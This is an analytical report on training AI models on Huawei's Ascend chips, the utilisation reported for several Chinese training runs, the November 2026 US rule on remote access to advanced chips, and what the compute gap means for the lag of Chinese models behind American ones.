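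*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of how this affects performance. It describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. V4's attention selects a small set of earlier tokens, whose data are scattered across memory. The attention kernels took about a quarter of the computing time, more than all the main matrix multiplications together. They used the chip's vector units only about 9.5% of the time, because they spent most of their time calculating addresses and gathering data. The matrix kernels kept their cores more than 90% busy.

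SIMT suits this kind of scattered work, and the 950 supports it in hardware. Huawei used some of the die for this even though it was making the die smaller. According to BestHub, the 950 can also read memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512, so it wastes less bandwidth when it needs only a small item. Both changes should help with models like V4, but how much they will help in training is not yet known.

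Huawei's latest software, CANN Next, also copies CUDA's vocabulary, so programmers organise threads into "blocks" and "warps" as they would on an Nvidia chip. Wccftech quotes a Reuters report that technology firms planned to use the 950PR more extensively than earlier Ascends, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. Familiar terms make kernels easier to write, but an expert who has tuned a kernel to the memory sizes and matrix instructions of an Nvidia chip must tune it again to make it fast on the 950.

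### What "trained on Ascend" can mean

Companies use "training" for several different jobs. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, which takes by far the longest continuous run on the most chips. Post-training adapts the pre-trained model, for example by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating those answers takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning, so the chips are largely doing inference. A firm can therefore truthfully say that it used Ascends in training even if it pre-trained nothing on them.

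Developers measure how well a training run uses its chips roughly as follows:

utilisation ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

The factor of six is a standard approximation for the number of training operations per parameter per token. For comparison, Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s.

| Model | Job | Chips | Utilisation | Who reports it |
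|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (135 billion parameters) | Pre-training | 8,192 Ascends | Over 50% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (718 billion) | Pre-training | About 6,000 Ascends | 30% | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 | Training, abandoned | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| LongCat-2.0 (1.6 trillion) | Pre-training | Over 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Not disclosed | Meituan |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | Post-training | Probably about 1,000 910Cs | 12%, then 34% after tuning | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |

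### Huawei's Pangu models and smaller cases

Huawei described both Pangu runs in papers published in 2025. Pangu Ultra is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and its large, regular matrix multiplications suit Ascend well. Pangu Ultra MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more communication between chips, and its utilisation was much lower, at 30%. The lower figure is more relevant because nearly all the leading Chinese models are now mixture-of-experts models. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) uses 30% as the standard assumption for large training runs on Ascend.

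The 50% figure is higher than Meta's, but it is a share of a lower peak. At 50% utilisation, one die of a 910C, with a 16-bit peak of about 400 trillion operations per second, would do half as much work as an H100 at 40%. Huawei's engineers could also change CANN when something went wrong, which Huawei's customers could not easily do at the time.

Two of those customers have made similar announcements with less detail. iFlytek, a speech and language technology company, says it trained its Spark X1 reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware, using Huawei's chips. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, on Ascends from start to finish. GLM-Image is far smaller than Z.ai's main language models. Both companies are on the US Entity List, so they have more reason than most to make Ascend work.

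Hugging Face also lists Ling, a model that Ant Group trained on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. Ling is poor evidence about Ascend unless Ant says how much of the training ran on each type of chip.

### DeepSeek's failed run and its return to Ascend

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascends. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a single training run and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The account originated with unnamed people who spoke to the *Financial Times* in August 2025 and blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and inferior software. Without an account from either company, it is hard to say how large the attempt was or which of the three problems ended it.

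DeepSeek and Huawei have worked closely since then. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, and within hours Huawei announced on a livestream that the 950PR and 950DT already supported it, Chow and Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek has served part of its own V4 traffic from Ascends since the first day.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek used Ascends to make V4. Cunningham says Reuters later reported that Ascends were used for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage. Zero Future Tech's *DeepSeek V4* says the V4 paper doesn't name the pre-training hardware, and concludes that it was "almost certainly" Nvidia's. That is a guess, though a sensible one after R2. AI Proem's *Part 2*, a newsletter analysis of the release, treats V4 as strong evidence for inference on Ascend but warns against extending that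 conclusion to training frontier models.

DeepSeek tested its new method of running experts on Huawei's and Nvidia's chips and found that it made each about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. These figures compare each chip with its own earlier speed, so they don't show whether Huawei's chip is as fast as Nvidia's. The newsletter Zero Future Tech overstates the result in Huawei's favour when it calls it confirmation of "performance parity".

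According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to roughly 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham calculates that this many accelerators could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, but finds no evidence in the transcript that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascends.

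Other developers have also post-trained V4 on Huawei's chips. When the model launched, TrendForce noted that Huawei was supplying reference code for fine-tuning it. In June the Shenzhen government said that all of V4-Pro's parameters had been post-trained on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex*, published in July, probably describes the same project.

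The paper reports a low starting figure of the kind most announcements leave out. With openly available code, utilisation was only 11.67%, and communication between chips took up 52% of the time. Communication with the model's experts accounted for less than 8 percentage points of that, thanks to the fast network. Most of the rest came from combining partial results and passing data from one group of layers to the next. After the team reorganised how it divided the model among chips, moved some work to ordinary processors and rewrote the slowest kernels, utilisation nearly tripled to 34.22%.

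A customer with good engineers can therefore get respectable utilisation from a 910C even on an awkward model, but one that uses the software without modifying it may get a third as much. The training improved V4-Pro's average score on a set of operations research problems from 70% to 77%. But the job was much smaller than pre-training, with about 10,000 examples in the fine-tuning stage, so the run provides little evidence about whether Ascends can stay stable for months.

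### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The strongest case for Ascend as a pre-training chip comes from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company that also develops AI models. Its model page, *LongCat-2.0*, describes pre-training on more than 35 trillion tokens with no "rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". In a rollback, engineers abandon recent progress and restart from an earlier saved copy. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's errors. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* puts the cluster at more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators.

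Meituan calls the hardware "AI ASIC superpods" and does not name the manufacturer, but Cunningham infers that it was probably Huawei. Meituan said that each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham argues that this rules out Huawei's 910C (128 GB) and points to the older 910B (64 GB).

The 910C may be the better guess, because Meituan's superpods contain up to 48 machines, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs. Each 910C has two dies with 64 GB of memory each, and software can treat each die as a separate accelerator. If Meituan counted that way, its 50,000 accelerators were about 25,000 chips, or about 65 CloudMatrix systems. Their total computing power would be similar to that of 50,000 910Bs, because a 910C is roughly two 910Bs in one package.

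Meituan doesn't disclose its utilisation, but one can estimate it. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so training took about 10²⁵ operations (6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens). The company says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". If it took two million, each accelerator averaged about 58 trillion operations per second, or 15% of the 400 trillion that one die can do. Cunningham's estimate of 1.7 million accelerator-days gives 17%.

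These averages include time lost to failures, restarts and saving copies of the model, so utilisation could still have been 30% while the system was running. They also leave out some of the arithmetic in attention, so they are slightly too low. Even so, the cluster probably averaged well under a quarter of its peak.

Meituan split the training across the chips in six ways and added checks for random memory errors. In a blog post that users quoted on Hacker News, the company said it had to build so much of the infrastructure itself because the software community around the chips it used was "still less developed" than Nvidia's.

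Cunningham reports that independent benchmarks place LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and well below the leaders. It did better in Meituan's own tests, scoring slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a difficult programming benchmark, but ten points below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The chips may not be the reason for the model's mediocre results, since data and methods matter at least as much. But no Chinese laboratory with a better record has yet shown that it can pre-train its best model this way.

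### How much weight the cases can bear

Companies have good reasons to announce training runs they complete on Chinese chips and to keep quiet about those they abandon, because they want to please the government and Huawei, which may have few chips to allocate. The failure to train R2 on Ascend became known only because people talked to a journalist, and there may be other unreported failures. The share of successes among published cases is therefore almost useless for estimating how often training on Ascend works.

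The individual successes are still informative, to varying degrees. Anyone can download and test LongCat-2.0, but outsiders can't confirm which chips Meituan trained it on. *SLAI T-Rex* comes from an officially backed project in Huawei's home city, but it reports the project's poor starting point and gives a breakdown of what went wrong, which an advertisement would omit. The Pangu papers are also detailed, but Huawei wrote them about its own product.

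Together, the cases indicate that Ascend has become stable enough for a determined team to pre-train a model on it. In 2025 even DeepSeek, with help from Huawei's engineers, could not complete a major training run. By mid-2026 at least one large company had probably done so on a much bigger cluster.

Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 (a B300 in a 72-chip rack) delivers eight to ten times as much useful training work as an Ascend 910C or 950DT, although its peak speed in comparable number formats is only about five times as high. This implies that the Nvidia chip does 1.6 to 2 times as much useful work per unit of peak speed. That factor comes from a model, not a side-by-side test, and it covers networks and breakdowns as well as software. Still, it is one of the few attempts to quantify the part of the gap that specifications leave out.

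### Whether scarcity will improve CANN

Some evidence now supports Epoch AI's hopeful scenario, in which Chinese laboratories short of chips help Huawei improve CANN. Huawei began releasing CANN's source code in August 2025, so outside developers can fix it. It is also connecting Ascend to PyTorch, vLLM and Triton, a language that lets programmers write kernels without managing most of the hardware's details. Epoch AI says Huawei has committed tens of thousands of its chips to building this community of outside developers.

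On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the libraries it uses for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026) describes them as a joint effort to reduce reliance on CUDA. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade between DeepSeek, which can't buy enough computing power, and Huawei, which has no frontier laboratory to prove its chips on.

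New DeepSeek models now run on Ascend much sooner after their release. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, SiliconFlow took a couple of weeks to get it running on Huawei's cloud. V3.2-Exp, released later that year, worked on Ascend on its release day. Shan and colleagues found that CUDA and CANN were the only software stacks with working support for V4 on the first day, which put Huawei ahead of AMD.

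All of this progress is in inference, which is a weakness in the argument, because engineers find and fix faults in the workloads they run. If laboratories serve models on Ascends but keep their Nvidia chips for pre-training, Huawei will get many reports of slow responses but few of the faults that appear in the sixth week of a training run on 50,000 chips. Cunningham says DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Tighter US controls could force them to use Ascends for those runs too.

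DeepSeek's tools may also help Huawei less than they seem to, because they reduce developers' dependence on CUDA without making them dependent on CANN. DeepSeek's developers increasingly write kernels in TileLang, a language designed to work with several makers' chips. This makes it easier to move a kernel from Nvidia to Huawei, but also from Huawei to Cambricon or back to Nvidia.

Nvidia's software keeps improving as well. In the six weeks after V4 came out, engineers raised the number of tokens a B200 could generate per unit of electricity by about two-thirds without changing the chip. Hugging Face claims that the Chinese ecosystem develops "much faster" than CUDA but offers no measurements. CANN probably improves faster in percentage terms because it is less finished.

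AI agents could shorten the process. The Shenzhen team built one, AuraKernel, that rewrites and tunes Ascend kernels. Nvidia's software lead comes largely from years of work by specialists, and China has few engineers who know Ascend well. That shortage will matter much less if agents can do most of the work. Nvidia's engineers can use agents too, but Huawei should gain more because so many of its kernels still need basic repairs. Forecasts of the software gap should give this argument more weight, since most assume that only people can make up CUDA's head start.

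### Dates for closing the software gap

Shan and Patel come closest to giving a date for parity. They expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027, and call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". Epoch AI, writing a month earlier, gave no date. It judged that CANN was years behind CUDA but had a viable path to becoming competitive.

The two views conflict less than they appear to. Shan and Patel examined how well the 950PR runs DeepSeek's models, for which some of China's best engineers have written the kernels. Epoch AI considered the whole range of work developers do on Nvidia's chips. A small laboratory with an unusual model and no help from Huawei would probably find Epoch AI's description more accurate.

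Shan and Patel's date is also a forecast of what one company will buy. DeepSeek could switch to Ascend in 2027 even if Ascend's software is still worse than Nvidia's, because it could not get enough Nvidia chips. Shan and Patel cite political pressure for a fully domestic system as a reason.

No calculation supports the claim that Ascend's ecosystem will trail until about 2030. Analysts can compare Huawei's and Nvidia's chip roadmaps, but there is no roadmap for fixing CANN's bugs, and the record so far is consistent with very different dates for catching up. Support for inference on DeepSeek's models went from weeks late to immediate in less than a year. In pre-training, the first large success is only months old, and the laboratories with the most to lose have not yet followed it.

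## What the gap means for training frontier models in China

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by about four years, but Chinese AI models trail American ones by months. One reason is that Chinese laboratories still do much of their work on Nvidia chips. The lag in models depends on how much computing power the laboratories can get, whoever makes the chips. In November 2026 the US government moved to close one of their main sources.

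### Where Chinese developers get computing power

Chinese developers use Nvidia chips installed in China, domestic chips such as Ascend, and chips rented in overseas data centres. Kok and colleagues report an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the computing power Chinese firms use. Wang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55% in 2025. If the chips installed in China split roughly the same way, and nearly all the rented chips are Nvidia's, then Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of the total.

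Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, projected that the overseas part would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That gain of 1.8 million is about twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

Estimates of Chinese firms' total are much rougher. If 1 million H100e is 30% of the total, the firms have about 3.3 million, of which 2.3 million are in China. But the Institute also estimated that overseas chips could make up about a third of the total by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. That implies 5.6 million H100e inside China by then. Adding the extra 3.3 million in one year would take nearly four times Huawei's expected output for 2026, so the Institute was probably counting on large imports from Nvidia or starting from a higher total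 than Wang's.

Rented chips matter out of proportion to their share because they can be newer. Export controls keep Nvidia's B300 out of China, but until November a Chinese firm could legally rent one in Malaysia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was already mapping these rentals in August, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew attention to them.

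Importing Nvidia chips into China now requires US approval, Beijing's permission and Nvidia's willingness to ship them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell China chips of the H200's class to case-by-case review, so the US might now approve them. But by November Nvidia had stopped shipping them, and Beijing was holding back about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

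An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so that shipment alone equals about 600,000 H100e, or two-thirds of Huawei's expected output for the year. Beijing could therefore relieve the shortage faster than Huawei can.

### The US rule of 16 November 2026

For years US law controlled the shipment of AI chips but not their rental. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

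The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not declare rental an export either, but it requires a licence for some sales of the chips themselves. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs one if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and the rule treats Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. The Bureau will review applications case by case.

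"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure in US export rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, but only about 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a job across linked sites.

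Data centres that already served Chinese clients above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Under this wording, they risk losing their supply of new chips but aren't ordered to disconnect any clients. An operator that doesn't want more American chips might take the risk, but most will want the next generation.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users, so ByteDance can presumably keep renting chips to rank videos. The same chips can also train a language model. The rule requires a new licence for that change of use, but this will be hard to enforce because it depends on knowing what the customer is running.

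Two other parts of the rule restrict indirect routes to advanced chips. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the seller files reports. The rule also makes it harder for foreign foundries to show that a Chinese designer's advanced chip falls outside the controls. Huawei had used a route of that kind to obtain TSMC wafers through Sophgo.

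How much computing power China will lose is still uncertain. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could grant licences generously or hardly at all. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group considers a path between a bargain with Beijing and strict enforcement more likely than either. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

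### How many Ascends a frontier run would need

If Chinese laboratories lose their rented Nvidia chips, could Ascends replace them for a large training run? Suppose an American laboratory trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days in FP8, at 40% utilisation. The number of operations is:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = 100,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶

That is about 60 times the computing power that went into Meituan's LongCat-2.0. An Ascend 950DT has half the H100's speed in FP8. If it reached 30% utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for its own mixture-of-experts model, the same run would take about 264,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

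| Utilisation | Length of run | 950DTs needed | Share of expected 2026 production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90 days | 198,000 | 62% |
| 30% | 90 days | 264,000 | 82% |
| 15% | 90 days | 528,000 | 165% |
| 30% | 180 days | 132,000 | 41% |

The 15% row is close to what Meituan's cluster probably averaged once time lost to failures is included.

In the 30% case, a single 90-day run would leave 56,000 of the year's 950DTs, which together have the peak speed of about 28,000 H100s. Every other laboratory in China would have to share them for experiments, training runs and any inference that needs fast memory.

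However, no laboratory will have 264,000 950DT chips soon. The largest known order is DeepSeek's, for at least 160,000, and buyers face waits of more than a year. DeepSeek could finish the run in about five months if it used all 160,000 for nothing else. If it kept half for experiments and serving its users, the run would take about ten months. American laboratories would probably have released a better model by then.

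The position is less bleak than the 82% figure suggests, because training doesn't use chips up and China has other chips. The 264,000 would be free again after three months. About 330,000 of the older 910Cs could do the same run in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will have made about a million of those by the end of 2026. A run on 100,000 H100s would need only about 4% of the roughly 2.3 million H100e inside China. So China as a whole has enough computing power for a frontier run, but it is spread among many owners, and most of it is already in use.

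Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, give a sense of how scattered China's computing power is. Using satellite images and public documents, they estimate for Epoch AI that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity for such sites, but chips are harder to get.

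Money is a smaller obstacle than chips, at least for the biggest firms. At the September price of about $37,000 each, 264,000 950DTs would cost nearly $10 billion. If that cost is spread over four years of use, a 90-day run accounts for about $600 million. Renting enough B300s for the same run would cost about $680 million at the late-November price. The difficulty is paying for the Ascends in advance, since $10 billion is more than Alibaba's capital spending from July to September.

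The calculation favours Huawei because it understates the time lost to failures. If Huawei's chips failed as often as those in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, a cluster of 264,000 Ascends would stop about 130 times a day, or once every 11 minutes. Huawei allows 10 minutes for a recovery, so the cluster would have almost no time to train unless the developer had software that kept most of it running when one part failed. An American laboratory with 100,000 H100s has a milder version of the same problem, with about 50 stops a day at that failure rate.

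The compute used for frontier training runs has also grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, McGuire found. If that continues, the equivalent run a year later would need 1.1 million 950DTs, or about 550,000 of the faster 960DTs. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects it to make just under 1 million H100 equivalents in all of 2028, or about as many 960DTs.

Renting chips below the new US limit would not make up the shortfall. The example run would take 32 years on 760 H100s. A run the size of LongCat-2.0's would take about six months, so Chinese labs could still train useful smaller models and run experiments under the rule.

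### Delays at Chinese laboratories

The most specific reports of harm come from unnamed people. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all its overseas computing power.

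Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably make Tencent's next Hunyuan models take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that Alibaba could scale back its long-term target for data centres.

| Company | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its November date | Two unnamed sources |
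| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Forecast by one unnamed source |
| Moonshot | Six months between major releases could become 12 or more | Forecast by unnamed sources, if all overseas access ends |
| Tencent | Longer training for future Hunyuan models | Forecast by its president |
| Alibaba | Possible cut to its data-centre target | Statement by its chief executive |
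| ByteDance | Bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia | Press report |

Most of these effects have not happened yet. The rule was a week old when the Z.ai and Moonshot reports appeared, and existing rentals can continue until February. The executives' statements also deserve some skepticism, because a company that is behind its rivals may welcome an outside reason for it, and Lau told investors that the loss would hit every Chinese firm alike. But Lau and Wu also had reason to play down the rule's effects, because they were giving bad news to shareholders.

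The Business Times reports that the price of renting a B300 fell, as one would expect, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. The 7% fall in rents is small and may have other causes. But if American firms do take over the capacity, the rule will help them as well as hinder their Chinese rivals.

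New Chinese models, strong or weak, will be poor evidence of the rule's effect for a while. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in the same week as the rule, so it must have trained the model beforehand. Much of the training for models released in early 2027 will also have taken place before the February deadline.

### From a chip gap to a model gap

The lag between Chinese and American models usually means the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and the first Chinese model matching it. In 2026 Brookings, the Washington research institution, put the lag of China's best models at "several months or more". In May Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said the generally accepted figure until then had been about seven months, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat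 as models may fall behind*, gives a forecast of up to nine months under the new pressure.

These are judgements more than measurements, because the result depends on the choice of tests. A developer that trains hard for a popular benchmark will look closer to the frontier than it is.

The formula that links the performance ratio of two chips to a lag in years can be turned round and applied to models. It shows why a large gap in computing power need not produce a lag of years. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best American models grows by a factor *G* each year, and a Chinese laboratory with equally good methods has *r* times less computing power. Then:

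lag in years = ln *r* ÷ ln *G*

*G* is 4.2 if only the size of training runs grows. Assuming better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, *G* is 12.6 and the follower catches up sooner.

| Computing power lost | Extra lag if *G* = 4.2 | Extra lag if *G* = 12.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 months | 2 months |
| Half | 6 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 13 months | 8 months |
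| 96% (a 25-fold gap) | 27 months | 15 months |

The last row corresponds to the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output. A seven-month lag is much shorter than the lag in that row. By this formula, it corresponds to a disadvantage of only 2.3 to 4.4 times, which is plausible for a well-equipped Chinese laboratory with Nvidia chips in China and abroad. Copying American work may explain some of the remaining difference.

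Losing the 30% of computing power that Chinese firms rent overseas would lengthen a seven-month lag to nine or ten months. Ahmed's forecast is similar, though the agreement may be a coincidence. Moonshot, a start-up that rents nearly all its computing power, would fall a further eight to thirteen months behind if it lost 80% of that power, so its reported fear of a year or more between releases seems reasonable.

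The rule should do more harm over several years than immediately, because it removes a source of growth. If American training runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year while Chinese runs only double, the lag will lengthen by about four to six months every year. Huawei's chips would also matter more each year, since a laboratory that can't rent Nvidia's latest chips has to rely on Ascends or other domestic chips to grow.

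RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a related argument, that export controls are less effective at stopping a single training run than at holding back a whole ecosystem. The arithmetic on Ascends supports this. China could assemble the chips for one large run, but that would leave fewer for experiments to find better methods and for serving users, whose payments fund the next model. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

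Running fewer experiments could become the more important loss. Rhodium Group puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, at the centre of the debate over export controls. If AI does more of the research, a laboratory with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers and more of their experiments. Its algorithms would then improve faster than its rivals'. The formula assumes equally good methods on both sides, so it would understate the lag.

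Money also limits Chinese computing power. Brookings points out that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba has since increased its capital spending to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $30 billion, but that is still less than a fifth of the American companies' average. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese laboratories would probably have bought fewer of them than American companies.

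### How Chinese laboratories could limit the damage

More efficient algorithms are the most familiar remedy. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is right, Z.ai can get the same quality with about a third of the memory, and Huawei's customers are short of memory.

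More efficient methods also help American laboratories, which can apply them to many more chips. Chinese developers publish much of their work, so their rivals can learn from it quickly. Efficiency narrows the gap only if the Chinese methods are better and stay better, or if extra computing power stops bringing much improvement. It does reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and many customers don't need the most capable models.

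Laboratories could also move inference to Ascends and keep their Nvidia chips for training. In Huawei's own test, a 910C served DeepSeek-R1 about 90% as fast as an H100, so the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 could in principle replace nearly 390,000 H100s for inference. A laboratory that used half its Nvidia chips for inference could double the number it trained on by moving that work to Ascends. By the formula above, doubling would gain it three to six months, more than losing the overseas 30% would set it back.

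In practice the gain will be smaller, because most of those 910Cs are already in use. In addition, many of the Nvidia chips in China are H20s, whose fast memory and reduced processing power make them good at inference but poor at training. Moving inference off H20s therefore frees very little computing power useful for large training runs.

Chinese developers can leave some of the inference to other companies at no cost, because they publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download and run. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. The November rule seems not to cover this, because it depends on whether a Chinese company receives the computing power, and an American cloud provider that serves a downloaded model to its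 own customers is not supplying a Chinese company. The Chinese developer needs fewer chips this way but loses most of the revenue.

Pooling computing power would help a single frontier model the most. If five laboratories with equal computing power combined it, the joint project would have five times as much as each had alone, worth eight to thirteen months in the formula. The government could push laboratories to pool, or they might do so on their own because of the shortage. Ho expects fierce competition for domestic computing power, in which Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba do best and Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals.

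But a pooled project needs its chips to run the same software and to be in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. Five laboratories that pooled a mixture of H800s, Ascends and Cambricon chips across a dozen cities would get much less than five times the useful computing power of one. Pooling would also leave China with fewer independent teams trying different ideas. Several of its best models have come from small companies that larger ones might have overlooked.

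### Chips and distillation

Meanwhile, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder to collect enough answers from their models for distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. Distillation can save a great deal of computing power, because the developer's own model doesn't have to try a problem thousands of times to find good solutions.

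One of The Business Times' sources said that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late. The same person said the computing restrictions could delay it further, into 2027. The delay up to late November is therefore evidence of the effect of those safeguards, and perhaps of ordinary problems with a very large model, rather than of the chip rule, which is sometimes blamed for it. Moonshot's and Tencent's forecasts do concern computing power.

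Anthropic also treats chips and distillation as separate issues in its scenarios for 2028. It wants the US government to tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation, and it expects American models to keep a commanding lead if both happen. The distinction is sound, although Anthropic has a direct interest in these policies because it competes with Chinese developers and its models are among those they are said to copy.

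The combined effect of restricting chips and distillation is hard to estimate because each restriction makes the other worse. A laboratory that can't distil has to generate more training data with its own model, which takes more chips. If it had plenty of chips, it would lose little time. A laboratory short of chips has more reason to distil. If both restrictions tighten together, the combined delay could be longer than the sum of the delays each would cause alone.

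The two causes should still have different effects in 2027. Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic affect every Chinese laboratory that relied on their models, whether it owns its chips or rents them, while the November rule hurts renters most. If Moonshot and MiniMax fall behind Alibaba and Tencent after February, the loss of computing power is the likelier cause. If Alibaba and Tencent slow down just as much, the limits on distillation probably mattered more, but these two companies also rent chips overseas, so the effects may be hard to tell apart.
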